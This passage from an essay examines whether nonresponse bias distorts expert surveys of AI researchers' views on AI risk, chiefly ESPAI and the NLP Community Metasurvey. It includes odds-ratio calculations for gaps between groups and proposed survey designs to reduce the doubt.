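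ESPAI's vague invitation is a strength, because selection can be large when people know the subject in advance. At the Harvard lecture that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience's median estimate before the talk was about ten times ESPAI's. ESPAI's emails still gave clues to the subject by naming some of the organisers and linking to earlier rounds. Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

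The completion rate is slightly less reassuring than it sounds, because it leaves out the 492 people (15% of those who opened the survey) who answered nothing. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so most of them probably left for unrelated reasons. Even if all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, including them would lower the share giving it at least 10% from 38% to 32%.

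The completion argument is also weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey. Of 738 people, 559 answered the long-run question. If the other 179 would also have been asked it, and all of them would have given less than 10%, the 2022 share giving at least 10% would have been 36% instead of 48%. Dropout from the 2022 survey could then explain the entire apparent fall in concern between 2022 and 2023, but only if nearly all of those who dropped out were unconcerned.

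The 5% median among people who had thought little about the subject is the best of the three arguments. Such people are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to raise the alarm, so the result is good evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median by responding in large numbers. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, so few were enthusiasts.

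Leaving out enthusiasts, however, doesn't recover the views of sceptics who didn't respond, such as Dietterich, who has presumably thought about the subject a good deal. The bias also need not be huge to move the median. On the long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. If they were 1.4 times as likely to respond as people who gave less, fewer than half of the whole field would give at least 5%, and the true median would be below 5%. It would probably not be far below, and Grace is right that only a huge bias could produce these results from a field that dismisses the risk.

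Bias could also run in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) provides some evidence of this from another kind of survey. It asked people whether they would join a survey panel made up of both humans and AI systems. Those who said they probably would scored 3.63 on a scale of positive attitudes to AI, against 3.13 for those who said they probably wouldn't. People who dislike AI have an obvious reason to avoid a panel with AI members, so the effect on an ordinary survey should be smaller. But an email about the future of AI progress may also appeal most to people who are excited about it. Even this wouldn't necessarily lower the average risk estimate, because many of them expect AI to have large effects, both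 good and bad.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link for explaining why. Of the twelve who did, two gave reasons connected with their opinions, saying they expected such research to help campaigns to slow AI down or to draw attention from other problems. Grace infers that opinion might account for about 10% of nonresponse, but doubts that the share is that high. The twelve are also unlikely to be representative of people who declined, because they were willing to explain why.

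### Why group differences need a separate defence

Even if the overall median is about right, the gaps between groups could be wrong. For instance, if concerned people were overrepresented among newcomers and underrepresented among veterans, the two errors could nearly cancel in the total while producing a gap between the groups that doesn't really exist.

As the earlier example of vision and language researchers showed, selection creates a gap only if it is stronger in one group than in the other. Odds show how much stronger it would have to be. If a share *p* of a group is concerned, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). Call the group's response advantage *k*, meaning that its concerned members are *k* times as likely to respond as its unconcerned members. Then

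odds among respondents = *k* × odds in the whole group

If two groups have the same *k*, dividing one group's odds by the other's cancels it. If the groups have identical views, any difference between their odds in the survey must come from different values of *k*.

In ESPAI 2023, 57.8% of all participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48.0% of veterans, those with 20 or more years in their field. The odds are 1.37 and 0.92, a ratio of about 1.5. Nonresponse alone could therefore produce the gap if the response rate of concerned researchers, relative to that of other researchers, were 1.5 times as high among everyone invited as among veterans. For example, suppose that 48% of both groups are concerned, that concerned veterans respond at the same rate as other veterans, and that concerned people in the wider group respond at 1.5 times the rate of others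 in that group. The survey would show 48% for veterans and (1.5 × 0.48) / (1.5 × 0.48 + 0.52), or 58%, for the wider group.

The next table shows the calculation for other gaps. The first three rows use shares worked out from ESPAI's published figures, and the last two use answers to the NLP survey's question about a nuclear-scale catastrophe.

| Comparison | Shares | How many times larger the response advantage must be |
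|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years in the field v. 20 or more | 61% v. 48% | 1.7 |
| Studied in Asia v. everyone else (smallest gap that fits the medians) | 50% v. 45% | 1.2 |
| Thought a lot v. everyone else (largest gap that fits the medians) | 50% v. 44% | 1.3 |
| Women v. everyone else | 46% v. 33% | 1.7 |
| Underrepresented minorities v. everyone else | 53% v. 30% | 2.6 |

A factor of 1.2 or 1.3 would be easy to overlook. A factor of 1.7 is larger than Christiano's guess for the whole response advantage, so it would require fairly strong selection in one group and little or none in the other, or selection in opposite directions. Smaller factors would be enough, though, if chance produced part of a gap.

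Nonresponse could plausibly have biased the comparison by seniority in either direction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the survey invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She expected the survey to attract junior people. If most senior researchers ignore it for the same reason, their views on risk hardly affect whether they respond. Junior researchers, who have more time, may decide whether to respond based on their interest in the subject. If those more interested in the subject are also more worried about risk, junior respondents would look more worried than senior ones even if junior researchers as a whole were not.

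Refusals like Dietterich's would have the opposite effect. He is a senior researcher who knew the survey from previous years and declined because he disagreed with its outlook. If many veterans did the same, those who responded are more worried than veterans in general, and the real gap is wider than the measured gap.

Differences in payment could have contributed to the regional pattern. Christiano notes that when people take a survey for the money, their opinions are less likely to affect whether they respond. But ESPAI's payment service could not pay everyone, and the invitation warned that people in some countries could only have a donation made to charity. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* had to use a separate service to pay people in China. If ESPAI could offer only donations there, interest in the subject may have had more influence on who responded, which could have contributed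 to the Asian group's higher median.

Name recognition probably made that gap look smaller than it is. Grace argues that people who had studied in the United States are more likely to have heard of AI Impacts. If its reputation attracts worried people or puts off sceptics, the survey would overstate worry in the North American group and so understate how much more worried the Asian group is.

Nonresponse is a poor explanation of the regional gap in expected dates for HLMI. The gap appeared in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, although the venues, the invitation and the size of the survey changed. Nonresponse could have produced it only if, in each round, people in Asia who expect HLMI soon or people in North America who expect it late were especially willing to respond. The 44-year gap in 2016 would have required very strong selection.

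Nonresponse can also hide differences. Industry researchers had the same median extinction estimate as academics, but they also had the lowest response rate of any group that Grace and colleagues checked. If the least worried people in industry were too busy building products to respond, the survey could have missed a real difference between industry and academia.

### How the NLP survey found its respondents

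The NLP Community Metasurvey is more exposed to these problems than ESPAI because it had no fixed list of invitees. Michael and colleagues advertised it on Twitter, through an email to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with flyers and stickers at the association's 2022 conference, and in personal emails to people who had published a lot. They donated $10 per respondent to a charity the respondent chose. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published enough to belong to the target population.

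The 5% in the table of response rates is therefore the share of eligible people who took part, and nobody knows how many of the others ever heard of the survey. This makes a check like AI Impacts' comparison harder to interpret, because a researcher missing from the results may have declined or may not use Twitter.

Michael and colleagues write that the low coverage leaves room for "potentially strong biases", and that their sample probably leans towards academics, senior people and their own personal networks. More than three-quarters of respondents followed or took part in discussions of the field on Twitter. Because much of the field's public debate takes place there, they suggest that the results may still be useful as a picture of that debate. This defence is reasonable for the survey's main purpose, which was to study the community's image of itself, but less so for comparing women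 with men or one continent with another.

They decided against reweighting, for reasons that also apply to other surveys. They had reliable figures only for the association's members, not for the target population. Some groups were so small that giving their answers more weight would mostly amplify noise. The few people in Asia who responded were probably not typical of researchers there, so giving them more weight could make the results worse.

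The gap by minority status is the hardest in the survey to explain by selection, which would need a factor of 2.6 to produce it. But the survey's recruitment was more open to selection effects than ESPAI's. If minority researchers who follow debates about AI harms on Twitter were especially likely to see and take the survey, while other respondents took it for many different reasons, recruitment would explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

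### Designs that would reduce the doubt

The easiest check is to compare early and late respondents within each region and career stage, which AI Impacts could do without a new survey if it still has the response dates. In 2022, about 8% or 9% of the people it invited responded before the reminders went out, and about 17% had responded by the end, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after a reminder. People who answer only after several reminders are probably more like nonrespondents than people who answer at once are. If the gap between newcomers and veterans were smaller among late respondents, that would suggest selection.

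Offering larger payments to a random subset would be a stronger test, because it would measure the views of people who normally ignore the survey. Suppose that $50 brings a response rate of 15%, with 38% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance, while $500 brings a rate of 30%, with 34% giving at least 10%. Half of the respondents in the $500 group would have answered for $50, and 38% of them give at least 10%. For the total to be 34%, 30% of the other half must give at least 10%.

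Lilly proposed a version of this with $100 payments to a random sample of 4,000. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". But in the FAQ she lists paying some people much more than $50 as a way to estimate the remaining bias. AI researchers are well paid, so the payment may have to be large to persuade more of them to respond.

Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 randomly chosen nonrespondents personally and urged them to answer, explaining that this would help to measure bias, but only three did. The dates those three expected for HLMI didn't suggest that nonrespondents thought it was further away, but three people are too few to settle the question. A follow-up with only one question might work better. If 60% of a random sample of nonrespondents answered it, the views of only about a third of the field would remain unknown, and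 the range of possible values for the 38% would shrink from 85 percentage points to 34, plus a margin of error.

For group differences, the best use of the money would be to sample by subgroup. If 5% of the people ESPAI invited have at least 20 years in their field, there are about 900 of them. AI Impacts could invite them all, along with 900 randomly chosen newcomers, and put its whole effort into those 1,800 people instead of all 18,000. A 60% response rate would bring in 1,080 answers. Grace puts the cost of paying respondents in 2023 at about $100,000, which would be enough for more than $90 each. AI Impacts would have to run the payment experiment and the follow-up within each group, because the comparison depends on whether concerned people's response advantage is larger in one group than in the other.

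It isn't clear that anyone can get 60% of AI researchers to answer a survey. Müller and Bostrom came closest when they surveyed people who had attended conferences they organised or hosted. Researchers may be more willing to answer someone they have met, or an organisation they already deal with. NeurIPS or ICML could put one question about catastrophic risk on the registration form, where authors would see it whether or not the subject interested them.
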